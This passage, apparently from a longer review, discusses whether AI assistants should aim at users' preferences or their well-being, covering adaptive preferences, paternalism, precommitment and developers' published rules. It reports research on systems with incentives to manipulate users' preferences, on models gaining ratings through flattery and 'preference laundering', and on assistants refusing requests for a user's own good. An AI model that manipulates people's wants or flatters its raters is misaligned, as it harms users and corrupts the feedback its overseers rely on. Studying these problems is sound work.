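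The same difficulty arises with people who care little about their futures. Suppose the student with the essay due tomorrow knows she will regret not learning to write, but cares much more about tonight. A designer who treats this as a bias is taking a view on how much people should care about later years, unless the student wishes she cared more. Yudkowsky can appeal to such a wish when he removes Fred's hatred of Steve, because Fred already hopes to outgrow it. If Fred were proud of his hatred, removing it would impose someone else's idea of good character on him.

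The assumptions a machine needs to interpret behaviour can also be either claims about what people want or norms about what they should want. If "Few people want to be lonely" is a claim about what people want, the machine should set it aside for a contented hermit. If the designers won't let the machine set it aside, whatever the hermit says or does, they are using it as a norm about what she should want.

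As a check, designers could decide how to inform Ebenezer before they know what he will choose, just as those who run Sobel's ice cream test can fix the procedure before they know which flavour will win. Suppose he gets an accurate forecast of a more sociable life and still prefers his money. If the designers then add more forecasts, and would stop only when he chose the sociable life, they are presenting an objective standard of well-being as a standard of rationality.

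A preference theorist can therefore idealise preferences without imposing a standard, as long as he corrects only mistakes that matter to what the person herself cares about. The drawback is that some people, perhaps including Ebenezer, will still want the same things as before.

Ebenezer is also in a worse position than the man with the petrol, who can smell what is in his glass. If an assistant claims that a better-informed Ebenezer would visit his sister, he can't consult that other Ebenezer to check. But the assistant could suggest that he spend an evening with her and judge for himself, like the parent Sobel mentions who tells a child "try it, you might like it".

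## Preferences shaped by circumstances or by the AI system

People's preferences can shrink to fit poverty, and an AI system could change them to fit whatever it can easily supply. An adapted preference is one that a person has lowered or altered to fit poor options. An induced preference is one produced by the same system that then satisfies it. Both pose difficulties for preference theorists, although influencing a preference isn't always objectionable. Nobody minds, for example, when a parent talks a child into trying pineapple and she likes it.

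### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2010), an essay first published in 1982, uses the fable against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his indifference hardly justifies keeping them from him.

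Suppose the fox's desire for grapes has a strength of 5. Heathwood's method of adding up desires gives the fox a score of −5 while he wants the grapes but doesn't have them, and 0 once he stops wanting them. If he had eaten them while he still wanted them, he would have scored 5. A preference theorist can therefore agree that the fox has missed something. But she must also count his change of mind as an improvement, and unless he would come to like grapes again, she can't say that giving him some now would benefit him.

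Giving up a want is sometimes an improvement. The Stoics advised people to want only what is in their power, and a runner who loses the use of her legs is lucky if she comes to care more about chess. Elster's "sour grapes" is a narrower process. Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that he thought it happens unconsciously, as a way to escape the discomfort of wanting what one can't get. His account leaves out whether the resulting life is good. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, therefore separates Elster's complaint, that such preferences are not autonomous, from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's objection.

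### People who have learned to want little

Sen objected that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still rank high in happiness or desire-fulfilment if he has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies".

One of Sen's examples is a survey of an area near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to figures quoted on a Pomona College course page, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows as a group were especially deprived in health and nutrition. According to the same page, such cases should not be taken at face value, since the women may have had other priorities. The survey also asked people how healthy they were, not what they wanted. A widow who wrongly thinks she is healthy may want good health as much as anyone, so a preference theorist can say that her preference is unsatisfied.

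Nussbaum's cases fit the objection better. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government campaign reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this, because they had never known anything else.

The argument from such cases runs as follows:

1. On a preference-satisfaction theory, a person is doing well if she gets what she wants.
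2. Some deprived people have come to want very little, and they get it.
3. So, on that theory, these people are doing well.
4. They are not doing well.
5. So the theory is false.

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum argues that fundamental entitlements must be partly independent of people's preferences, because unjust conditions often shape those preferences. She also reports Sen's point that a planner who measures development by satisfaction will tend to favour the status quo. She concludes that political principles need her list of central capabilities.

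In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) acknowledges that the list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. She argues that governments should only make these things available, so that a woman can still turn them down. But she concedes that the list relies on an idea of choice that involves more critical reasoning than many people do. A woman who follows custom without question might find even this idea of choice foreign.

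### What a preference theorist can reply

A preference theorist could discount wants with a bad history, much as courts set aside contracts that people signed under threat. But every want has some history, so the theorist has to say which histories are bad. If the bad histories are the unjust or harmful ones, she needs a standard of justice or harm that doesn't come from the person's wants. She could avoid this by discounting only wants that people acquired unconsciously, as the fox did. But she would then have to discount the runner's love of chess if it developed without the runner noticing, while counting in full the small ambitions of a woman who carefully reasoned that hoping for more would only hurt. Discounting also removes wants without adding any, so if the women in the village had no desire for clean water, ignoring their contentment would not give them one.

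When people's circumstances have kept them from wanting something, a theorist can supply the missing desire by asking what they would want if they had better options. Women who had got used to clean water would presumably not go back to living without it, and in such cases the theorist can define "better" as whatever people prefer after trying both. This definition is less useful when each option changes the person who judges it. A woman brought up to think study is unsuitable for her and the graduate she might have been could each reject the other's life. The theorist needs a standard independent of both lives to call the graduate's options better. Having more options is also not automatically better, since someone who could afford champagne every night might come to feel deprived without it.

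*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* identifies another drawback of this approach. The more conditions a theorist puts on the desires that count, the more easily a government can use her theory to override the desires people actually have.

The theorist can also count other wants that deprived people still have. The women in the village presumably wanted their children to stay healthy, and dirty water frustrated that want whether or not they knew it caused illness. A person can also want something without craving it. If the women would have accepted a clean well as soon as anyone offered one, then in an ordinary sense they wanted it all along. Nussbaum reports that after the campaign they began to ask the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, as one would expect if they had mainly lacked hope. But the campaign may instead have given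 them new wants, and we can't tell from her account which explanation is right.

This last reply is the strongest because it relies only on wants that people actually have. It removes most of the support for premise 2, since few people can be so resigned that poverty frustrates nothing they care about. If such people exist, the theorist must either accept that they are doing well or judge them by a standard they don't share.

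### Khader's warning

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks that identifying adaptive preferences requires an objective standard, though a vague one will do. In her 2011 definition, which LibreTexts quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their basic flourishing, and we don't think they would have formed it in better conditions. Khader restricts the standard to basic flourishing because people in different cultures agree more about that.

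Khader also warns that outsiders often see adapted preferences where there are none. They may attribute a choice to someone's attitude when an obstacle explains it, as when a woman stays with a violent husband because she has nowhere else to go. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a mother eats last so that her children get enough. Or they may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Khader therefore wants aid workers who suspect adaptation to discuss it with the people concerned and try to work out with them what to do.

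Another reason for care is that the evidence for widespread adaptation is mixed. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed in full-time education at 16 when they had the option. But David Clark concluded in 2009 that research in developing countries gave the adaptation argument only limited support. Khader's first objection also applies to Burchardt's finding, because a teenager from a poor family may leave school to earn money while still wanting an education.

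An AI assistant can make a mistake by taking a request at face value or by assuming that the person has settled for less. Suppose a cleaner asks for help applying for another cleaning job. If the assistant has learned from thousands of similar requests that cleaners want cleaning jobs, it will never mention a training course. If it assumes that she has given up hope of anything better, it may lecture someone who chose the job because the shifts fit school hours. It could ask her what she is looking for.

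### Preferences that a system produces

People who adapt to poverty may stop complaining about it, and an AI system can also change what people want, but in that case a company may benefit from the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the formal study of this problem to a 2022 paper by Micah Carroll and others, which showed that recommender systems can have an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a commercial or political version of the problem, which it calls "preference laundering". Over many conversations, the user adopts the system's objectives as her own wishes, so the system then appears to be serving her.

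*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest framework for preferences that change or can be influenced. It starts from the usual model of an AI agent, a Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers.

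Carroll and his co-authors add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the next states of the world and the person. If one way of acting is best according to every θ she could reach, the agent should follow it. Otherwise the model doesn't determine what is best until someone decides which θ should do the evaluating. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the same point more briefly, observing that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change.

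### A book or a clip

Suppose that a system chooses what a user does with her evenings. She values a book at 6 and a video clip at 4. After a month of clips, she values them at 2 and 9, and the change is permanent. A month of books leaves her tastes as they were. The system plans two months ahead, and to keep the numbers small, each month counts once:

| Whose evaluation counts | Two months of books | Two months of clips | What the system should choose |
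|---|---|---|---|
| Her first preferences | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Books |
| Her last preferences | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 | Clips |
| Her preferences at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Clips |
| Her preferences at the time, with a ban on influence | 12 | Forbidden | Books |

Mixing books and clips never does better than the system's choice in any row.

A system that uses her first preferences gains nothing by making her easier to please. But if she discovers clips through a friend and, after thinking about it, still prefers them, the system will keep choosing books, which she now values at 2. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The system can also lock in bad influence. A user who arrives after a month of clips on another app already values books at 2 and clips at 9, so the system will always choose clips for her.

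Initial preferences can also lead a person into a life they hate. Carroll and his co-authors adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable he was.

The argument for using people's last preferences is that people usually know more by then. In the example, however, the system shapes those preferences. It can satisfy the user by making her easier to satisfy, and any complaints she made beforehand are ignored. Carroll and his co-authors think that standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A model can therefore earn a better rating by influencing the rater's judgement, for example through flattery.

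Counting her preferences at the time gives the same result, but takes longer. Over one month, books score 6 and clips score 4. Over n months, books score 6n and clips score 9n − 5, so clips score higher from the second month on. Carroll and his co-authors prove a general version for simple cases with a single, irreversible change of preferences: if the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Planning less far ahead can still create bad incentives. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a short-sighted system chooses it, while a far-sighted one may not.

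The ban on influence that seems right for this user looks worse if we swap clips and books. Suppose she values clips at 6 and books at 4, and a month of books would change these values to 2 and 9. Under the ban, the system has to keep showing her clips, although most people would be glad to see her become a reader. The numbers are the same as before, so no rule that uses only the numbers can allow one change and forbid the other. The ban would also prevent a system from changing people's preferences in the ways that good teachers and therapists do.

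Influence is also hard to define. Carroll and his co-authors measure it against how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. By that standard, if her friends would have got her hooked on clips anyway, a system that kept her reading would break the ban on influence.

Carroll and his co-authors propose allowing influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that every version of the person who might result would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no help from the system. In the example, this depends on what she would otherwise do with her evenings. If she would read books anyway, clips fail the test because her first preferences rate clips at 8 and books at 12, so the system can only recommend what she was already doing. If she would otherwise do something worth 0 to her, books and clips both pass, and the test doesn't choose between them. Carroll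 and his co-authors compare eight objectives and conclude that each one either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Another solution, suggested by Russell's target of preferences over whole futures, is to ask the user at the outset whether she wants to become someone who prefers clips. Carroll and his co-authors acknowledge that their model can't express such a preference directly. If she has a firm view, asking is much better than guessing. But her answer is one of her initial preferences, and it may change too.

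### Governing influence instead of banning it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this framework but think it leads to too much caution. Doing nothing always passes the test of unambiguous desirability, so they expect a system following it would often do nothing. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and want designers to limit it rather than try to prevent it.

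On their view, a person's preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to general values. A system should promote her well-being, which for them includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences, but within limits on how it changes her. One limit concerns conflict between the layers. If she thinks of herself as a reader, a growing taste for clips conflicts with that identity, and the system has a reason not to encourage it. Another limit is that she should be able to look back on what happened without regret.

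Neither limit rules out the change in the example. The conflict between her identity and her taste for clips would also disappear if she stopped thinking of herself as a reader, and a system that measured only conflict would score that as a success. Kanwal and Tran assess regret from her final preferences, so if she ends up loving clips, they would find no regret. They intend further limits on manipulation to exclude such cases, but designers would still have to decide how much change is too much.

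It is also uncertain how strongly real systems change what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their original preference was weak. They also cite a randomised trial before the 2018 US elections, in which people who gave up Facebook reported higher well-being and became less politically polarised. The trial suggests that people were using something that did them little good, but it doesn't show that Facebook had changed their preferences. A jump from 4 to 9 in a month may also be unusual.

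### Whether an objective standard settles the case

An objective theorist can distinguish the user who drifts from books to clips from the one who moves the other way. Suppose the theorist values a month of books at 7 for her and a month of clips at 3, whatever she prefers. Two months of books then score 14 and two months of clips 6, even if the system makes her prefer clips. This is an advantage over scoring by her last preferences, because the system can't improve its score just by changing what she prefers.

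Some objective standards lack this advantage. For a hedonist, pleasure from an induced taste still counts. If the numbers in the table measure enjoyment at the time, the hedonist has to recommend clips, by 13 to 12.

Targeting a person's objective well-being does not remove the AI system's incentive to influence her. Suppose reading books is good for her, but she will read only when she feels like it. The system then has a reason to make her feel like it, possibly by methods she would resent. It also has to learn what is good for her partly from what she says and does, which it can change.

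Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, focuses on how a person holds a preference. Ruan claims that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent to the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment that the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. The person needs real options, an understanding of the consequences and the ability to refuse or leave. Ruan gives little argument for this claim, but it explains why a good teacher's influence seems acceptable. A pupil who comes to love novels can usually say what she sees in them and is free to stop reading.

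A preference theorist could accept much of this, since she already requires idealised preferences to be informed and reflective. She would disagree about a user who had happily given up the ability to revise her tastes, because Ruan counts that ability as part of the user's good whether or not the user wants it. A new preference for clips over books also appears to meet the conditions if the user knows what the clips have done to her, could easily stop watching them and is glad of the change.

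The claim that she is still worse off assumes that books are better for her than clips. Khader's standard of basic flourishing doesn't imply this, since someone can be healthy, safe and well fed while watching clips every evening. A fuller list of goods might imply it, but people disagree about how best to spend an evening, even if they agree that hunger is bad for everyone. Finnis's list includes both play and aesthetic experience, and a funny clip could count as either.

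## Targets that combine preferences and well-being

Researchers have proposed several ways for an assistant to consider both what a user wants and what is good for her. It might treat her wants as evidence of what is good for her, or let her decide which long-term aims it should hold her to. The problem with all of these proposals is that somebody's judgement has to prevail when she wants something that seems bad for her.

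### Wants as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposed one of the simplest combinations in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), a book about economics. He denies that well-being consists in getting what one wants. In his view, a person's preferences rank her options by everything that matters to her, including morality and other people. A mother may prefer to give her savings to her son without thinking it best for herself. But Hausman thinks preferences are good evidence of well-being when people choose for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge well.

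If an assistant used this approach, the weight it gave a user's preference would depend on how well she judges. Suppose she picks the better of two options 80% of the time, the assistant picks it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. She is right and the assistant wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. So when they disagree, she is right 63% of the time, and the assistant should defer to her. If her accuracy falls to 60% when she is tired, she is right in only 39% of their disagreements, and the assistant should overrule her.

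Under this rule, the better judge of a user's well-being decides, however small the difference in judgment, so a company that improved its model would also reduce its users' control over their own lives. Hausman's view is therefore still open to the charge of imposition, because its standard is well-being, whether or not the user accepts that standard. Someone who shared his view could still let the user decide, but would need a separate principle, such as Mill's, to explain why.

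### Standards that fit a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also treats preferences as evidence, but proposes a different target. Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors begin by breaking the preferentist approach into four theses:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
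- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

Someone could accept one thesis and reject another, though most alignment methods assume at least two. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors criticise all four. People can't always rank their options. The graduate choosing between knowledge and friendship, for example, may be unable to. An agent can use expected utility theory to work out how to pursue its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. A single person's preferences change too much to give a definite target. And to combine many people's preferences, designers have to compare one person's gains with another's, which utility theory alone can't justify.

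Zhi-Xuan and co-authors would replace preferences with standards that suit a system's social role. They think training on ratings already partly works this way. A rater who picks the more harmless of two replies is applying a standard the developers gave her, even though she might prefer to receive the other reply.

The standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person prefers, or that her preferences at work also hold at home. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand her options without claiming to know which is best. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate request, and lets them develop without manipulating her. It may also talk an angry person out of hurting someone, or refuse to help.

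Roles avoid one weakness of Aristotle's function argument. It is doubtful that human beings have a function, but an assistant has a job, as a carpenter does, because people gave it one. The right way to help the student with her essay could therefore depend on the system's role. A tutor provided by her school should coach her, since its job is to teach. A general assistant's role doesn't settle whether to coach her or write the essay, because respect for her autonomy favours writing it, while respect for her values may favour coaching.

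Zhi-Xuan and co-authors want the people whom a system affects to negotiate its standards. For the school's tutor, these would include students, parents and teachers. Neither a student nor the company could then overrule the agreed standard alone. Because real negotiations are slow and never cover every case, Zhi-Xuan and co-authors also allow standards that people would hypothetically agree to. Where a system has little effect on anyone but its user, they think people who disagree can each run one that suits them.

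A student who took part in the negotiation and accepted the result can't complain that anyone imposed it on her. The designers have a weaker answer to that complaint if her agreement is only hypothetical. If she says she would never have agreed, they can reply only that she would have if she had been reasonable, and that reply requires a standard of reasonableness.

### Values in more detail than a ranking

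A ranking of someone's options leaves out her reasons for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) points out that a person who puts her career ahead of her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and that her preferences look the same either way. An assistant that knew only her preferences could not tell which was true.

Edelman and his co-authors are also dissatisfied with written principles, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, because a model can't reliably apply undefined terms to new cases. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

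Edelman and his co-authors propose "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind a person's values and how those values fit together. If a user asked about her health, an assistant with such a model might work out that she cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains a language without choosing what anyone says. A thick model would set aside addictions and passing fads but would not choose among the values that remain. They accept that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

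Proponents of the grammar say it imposes no particular vision of flourishing, but they want it to pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love, responsibility and community. The life's passion of the man who counts blades of grass might not qualify. Whoever wrote the grammar would then have overruled him, even though nobody had ranked his values against anyone else's.

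Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had already tested a version of the idea in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). They showed a representative sample of 500 Americans three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what the chatbot should pay attention to when replying, and summarised each answer as a value. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows point towards the values that people considered wiser.

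89.1% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not named anyone an expert in advance.

The participants set this standard themselves and could correct each other, which addresses much of the worry that companies will write standards to suit themselves. But people can feel represented without being better off, and the study did not measure whether the resulting advice helped anyone. About one in ten participants did not call the graph fair. If these people would still object after thinking it over, a system trained on the graph would impose a standard on them.

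### Principles that people could choose fairly

Gabriel expects people to keep disagreeing about how to live even if someone discovers the true morality, because evidence and argument would not convince everyone. He therefore looks for fair principles instead of true ones, and considers three ways to choose them. Such principles could give users a good deal of control within objective limits, as Mill's harm principle does.

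One approach Gabriel considers is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, and his main candidate is human rights. Rights against violence have wide support, but they don't help an AI decide what to do about an essay. A positive right, such as a right to education, would help more but has less support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents disagreed about what these words meant, and few came from regions such as Africa or South America.

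Another way is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would choose safety, probably human control and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst off. The veil could also help decide how much guidance an assistant should give. Someone who might turn out to be a hermit has a reason to reject a system that presses friendship on everyone. But she might also turn out to be Sherlock, who judges that he should give up his drug and could use help. So she might choose a system that lets each person decide how much guidance to receive.

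The last way is to combine people's views by adding them up or voting. This can fail even with three voters. Suppose that the student, her teacher and her father rank what the assistant should do about her essays:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Write them | Draft them with her | Only coach her |
| Teacher | Draft them with her | Only coach her | Write them |
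| Father | Only coach her | Write them | Draft them with her |

Two of the three prefer writing to drafting, two prefer drafting to coaching, and two prefer coaching to writing. Whatever the assistant does, a majority would prefer something else. Gabriel notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every rule for combining rankings violates some mild, reasonable conditions.

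In all three approaches, a user helps choose the principles but can't set them aside afterwards. This answers the pluralism and power versions of the charge well. But principles acceptable to nearly everyone will include little about what makes a life go well.

### Flourishing on the user's terms

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support well-being as well as avoid harm. The authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare alignment research to psychology, which for most of the twentieth century focused much more on illness than on living well. They want AI's support for flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that users and communities decide what the system should aim at. One person might choose a system that simply follows instructions, while another chooses one that promotes her long-term development.

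Laukkonen and his co-authors distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for her.

This approach handles Sherlock's case well. Sparks and Wright found that the economic model gives no reason to side with his better judgement, but if he authorises an assistant to help him quit, his consent supplies that reason. Ebenezer, however, has no higher-order goal that his work frustrates, and he has authorised nothing. The assistant may mention his sister, but if he isn't interested, it has to help him get richer.

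The standard is therefore close to an idealised preference, and well-being matters only if the user makes it one of her goals. But Laukkonen and his co-authors also reject satisfying preferences "regardless of whether they are appropriate", so someone other than the user would have to decide which preferences are inappropriate. They want many communities and institutions to share such decisions, which would limit any one company's power. A user who disagreed with all of them could still object that their judgment was being imposed on her.

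### Choosing a coach

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *Position*. They want companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary assistant could stay as it is. A user would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. When the coach disagrees, it should briefly explain why, referring to her stated goals or the evidence. She can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

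Anderson and his co-authors give the example of a user who keeps asking what someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Repeated for weeks, it may delay an honest look at the relationship, but no rating of a single reply would penalise it. They suggest three kinds of training signal:

- The cheapest would score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty.
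- A more expensive one would use a model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out.
- The most expensive would compare whole conversations by whether they led to less regret or greater clarity.

The coach would also watch for patterns such as lost sleep, growing distress or reliance on the assistant for everyday decisions. If it noticed one, it could slow the conversation, mention the pattern and ask whether the user wanted it to take a different role. This partly answers a doubt in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which describes switchable modes as several narrow solutions stitched together.

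Anderson and his co-authors deliberately avoid choosing a theory of well-being. Some of their measures, such as progress towards goals, depend on what the user wants, while others, such as accurate beliefs, need not. A user who opts in therefore accepts a standard that the developers have largely written, although she can leave at any time. Anderson and his co-authors want companies to publish what each mode aims at, and they concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can steer people. The label "well-being mode", for example, suggests that anyone who declines is choosing against her own good.

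### How long the long run is

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) criticize what they call alignment myopia and consider effects over months and years. They group these effects under four headings: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. They cite a year-long study in which AI at first made cancer specialists more productive, but the specialists' expertise then gradually eroded.

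Some of the research they review concerns students. Relying on AI can make students feel competent while they learn less, although carefully designed tools can help them learn. Students who are good at managing their own learning may cope better. Many others are still learning to judge when they need help, and using AI may weaken that judgement. This is a problem for opt-in modes, because the students who would benefit most from a coach may be the least likely to realise it.

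An assistant that looks further ahead still needs a rule for how much the future should count. Suppose that having the essay written tonight is worth 5 to the student, and that by missing the practice she loses 1 in every later month. If each month counts 20% less than the one before, her future losses are 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4, so the assistant should write the essay. If each month counts only 10% less, the losses add up to 9, and it should coach her. Whether the assistant should write or coach therefore depends on a percentage that developers may think of as a technical setting.

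Denton and her co-authors don't want one fixed conception of long-term welfare to replace people's immediate preferences. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and by which values, but leave the answers open. They also warn that a similar change didn't solve the problem in recommender systems, where platforms moved from clicks to "long-term value" but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back.

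The proposals assign authority as follows:

| Proposal | What sets the standard | Part the user's wants play | Who prevails in a conflict | Escapes the charge of imposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman's evidential view | Well-being, whatever it consists in | Fallible evidence | The better judge | No |
| *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* | Norms for the system's role | Evidence, and something a good assistant respects | The agreed norms | For those who agree |
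| Edelman and colleagues | Values that people express and explain | Raw material, without addictions and fads | Whoever defines what counts as a value | Partly |
| Gabriel | Fairly chosen principles | They direct the system within limits | The principles | Mostly |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | The user's higher-order goals | They set the aims | The user, unless others judge her preference inappropriate | Mostly |
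| Anderson and colleagues | Long-term outcomes that developers choose to measure | They choose the role and goals | The user | Mostly, since she can leave |
| Denton and colleagues | Long-term well-being, not yet specified | One objective among several | Not settled | Depends on who specifies it |

### Monday's choice and Friday's

Suppose the student chooses the coach on Monday, with an essay due at midnight on Friday. On Friday evening she has written nothing, and she demands the concierge. Anderson and his co-authors let users switch at any time, so she gets her essay. Monday's choice still helped, because she had a coach all week, and on Friday the coach can remind her why she wanted one. But she can override that choice on Friday evening, when she most needs it to hold.

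One could instead treat Monday's choice as binding. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes. Hardly anyone thinks the crew wronged him.

Ulysses's case has several features that most choices of mode lack. He foresaw exactly what he would ask for and told the crew to ignore it. He knew that the song would cause the request, not new information about where the ship should go. The crew untied him once they were out of earshot, and obeying him before then would have killed him. The student, by contrast, only picked a role from a menu. She asked the assistant to challenge her, not to hold her to anything, so her choice on Friday should prevail.

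It would be different if she had said on Monday, "Don't write it for me this week, however much I ask." Even then, the assistant would have good grounds to refuse on Friday only if she was asking for a reason she had expected and rejected in advance, such as panic at an empty page. If her father had gone into hospital on Wednesday, she would probably have made an exception had she foreseen it.

It doesn't matter much that she made Monday's choice first. Suppose she had enthusiastically signed up for a term with the harshest coach available, and two weeks later, sleeping badly, had calmly asked to stop. Few people would hold her to the earlier choice. A preference theorist can say the calmer choice better reflects what she wants overall, and an objective theorist can say it is better for her health. Both rely on something besides the order of her choices.

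Under Dutch law, people with a recurrent mental illness can bind themselves much as Ulysses did at the mast, by signing a directive that asks for treatment during a future episode even if they refuse it at the time. Doctors still need a judge's approval before treating someone against her will. By contrast, an assistant that refused to switch would have to decide by itself whether the student's conditions applied.

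The assistant would also be less reliable than Ulysses' crew, who couldn't hear him. It reads everything the student writes, and the models that Mishra and colleagues tested often gave way once someone stated a preference. Even if the assistant did hold firm, she could use another chatbot.

A delay might work better. If she asks for it in advance, the assistant could make any switch to the concierge take effect the next morning. This would allow for a lasting change of mind while resisting a brief one. But if an essay were due at midnight, the delay would amount to a refusal, so she would need to know her deadlines before agreeing to it.

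### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Developers already have to decide such cases, and some publish the rules they train their models to follow. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude's help to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and that by helpfulness it doesn't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults "capable of determining what is good for them".

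These aims can conflict, and the last one is ambiguous. If "determining what is good" means making something good, a user can't be wrong about her deep interests. If it means judging what is good, she may be capable of judging and still make mistakes. Anthropic doesn't need to choose between these meanings as long as Claude offers its view and leaves the decision to her.

In the version of Claude's constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities.

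OpenAI's Model Spec gives somewhat more weight to the user's freedom. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for that freedom among the things the Spec defines. Under the February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), the assistant "may politely push back" when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". OpenAI adds that the assistant should then respect the user's decision. On dependence, OpenAI later introduced a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which covers loneliness better than it covers lost skills.

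Neither company defines a person's interests precisely, so the model has to fill in the details. Edelman and his co-authors would regard this as the usual weakness of written principles. The rules also state only what the companies intend, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

The two sets of rules lead to much the same result for the student who wants only a certificate. She resembles the person in Anthropic's example who wants code, because on reflection she would still want the essay written for her, so Claude would have little reason to refuse for her own good. It might have reason to refuse for the sake of her teacher and classmates, since Anthropic ranks ethical behaviour above helpfulness, but that would not be paternalism. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant could mention that she would learn more by writing the essay herself,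 and would then leave the decision to her.

If the student has told the assistant that she hopes to become a journalist, Anthropic's rules give Claude a reason to offer coaching before an essay, and OpenAI's rules permit a similar suggestion. If she insists, both companies' rules favour giving her the essay out of respect for her judgement, unless something else rules it out. If she hasn't mentioned any plans, the assistant can't tell whether she wants to be a journalist or wants only the certificate, so it would do best to ask.

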